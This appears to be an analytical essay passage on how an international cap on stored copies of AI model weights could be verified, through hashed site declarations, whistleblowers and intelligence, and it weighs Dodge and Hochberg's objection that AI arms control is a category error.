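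Inspectors could check a list of sites without seeing all of it. Suppose a state has ten vaults. It writes each address in a separate file, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the address by hashing likely places, and gives the rival only a hash of each file. The rival picks one hash at random. The state reveals the matching file, the rival confirms the hash, and inspectors visit within hours. Staff can then move the drives to another site, as they could not move a missile silo, and submit a new hash. If one of the ten entries is false, each pick has a 10% chance of exposing it, but this method cannot detect an eleventh vault that the state left off the list.

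Harack and colleagues describe a related idea for chips: monitoring hardware that reports what the chips do while making them hard to locate. If this worked for vaults, a rival could know how many declared copies existed without knowing where to strike. The state holding the copies could then comply safely, but the cap would do much less to preserve the rival's power to destroy the model. Its main benefit would be to leave fewer copies for thieves to target.

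In another chapter of the collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and run through the whole economy. An inspector at a nuclear reactor learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, they argue, but checking an AI model might require access to its algorithms, its training data and the way the army uses it. This argument is weaker against a copy cap than against most rules for AI, because an inspector who only compares hashes doesn't need to know what the model can do. But a military backup and a commercial one look the same, so a search for hidden military copies would have to include every company's storage.

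### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal a copy that instruments would miss. An engineer might report an extra drive, or a spy might learn of a vault from a guard. Whistleblower programmes cost little and need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues note that their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret datacentre that 500 people know about would almost certainly be reported within the year, but a hidden backup that three people know about would have only about a 6% chance of being reported. Harack and colleagues add that a determined state can give secret work only to people it trusts and keep everyone else who knows about it away from inspectors. Interviews have the same weakness, although a clumsy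 lie or conflicting accounts could give inspectors a reason to look further.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden copies without the other state's permission, and may already know more than any inspector would learn. But failing to find a hidden copy doesn't show that none exists. An agency that does find one may hesitate to say so, because publishing the evidence could reveal its source. Under MAIM it also has a reason to stay quiet because its state can add the secret vault to its list of targets, and a complaint would give the owner time to move the drives.

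Even so, the risk of exposure may deter a state that would lose a lot if caught cheating. Cankaya describes this kind of deterrence as working when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 6% yearly chance of detection, the penalty has to be about 17 times the yearly benefit of the hidden copy. A penalty that large relative to the benefit is plausible for a state that keeps an extra copy out of caution, but much less so for one that expects the copy to save its bid for dominance.

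### The objection to counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and treaties can cap. They wrote their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that states compete over what goes into it, such as chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. The same model can write a legal document and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They list computing time and model weights among the things that inspections and ceilings can't control. By their own account, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section that makes this case, and they edited it.

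They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would force American companies to comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They propose instead that the United States deny China access to advanced chips, tools and cloud services without asking for its cooperation.

The argument about legal documents and fraudulent emails is a good objection to rules on how people use AI, but it doesn't apply to a copy cap, which limits the number of copies regardless of what the model does. The argument about cheating is a more serious objection to a cap, because a state that complied would give up protection while a rival could keep a hidden drive with little risk of discovery.

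Dodge and Hochberg overstate their case on chips. Harack and colleagues point out that significant AI systems need far more hardware than cyber weapons do, and that hashes and similar techniques can confirm facts about a computation without exposing its secrets. They say that some earlier studies judged AI verification politically infeasible without considering those techniques. Dodge and Hochberg also admit that some chips get past present controls, yet their own plan depends on governments tracing chips well enough to keep them from China. An inspector would need much the same ability to count chips under a treaty.

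These replies depend partly on methods that are not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research, and Cankaya's design is a draft with major components that nobody has built. A government asked to sign a chip agreement today would have to rely heavily on inspectors, informants and its own spies. It would still need them to check for stored weights after the technical methods matured, because those methods work only by examining a chip, a cable or a known drive.
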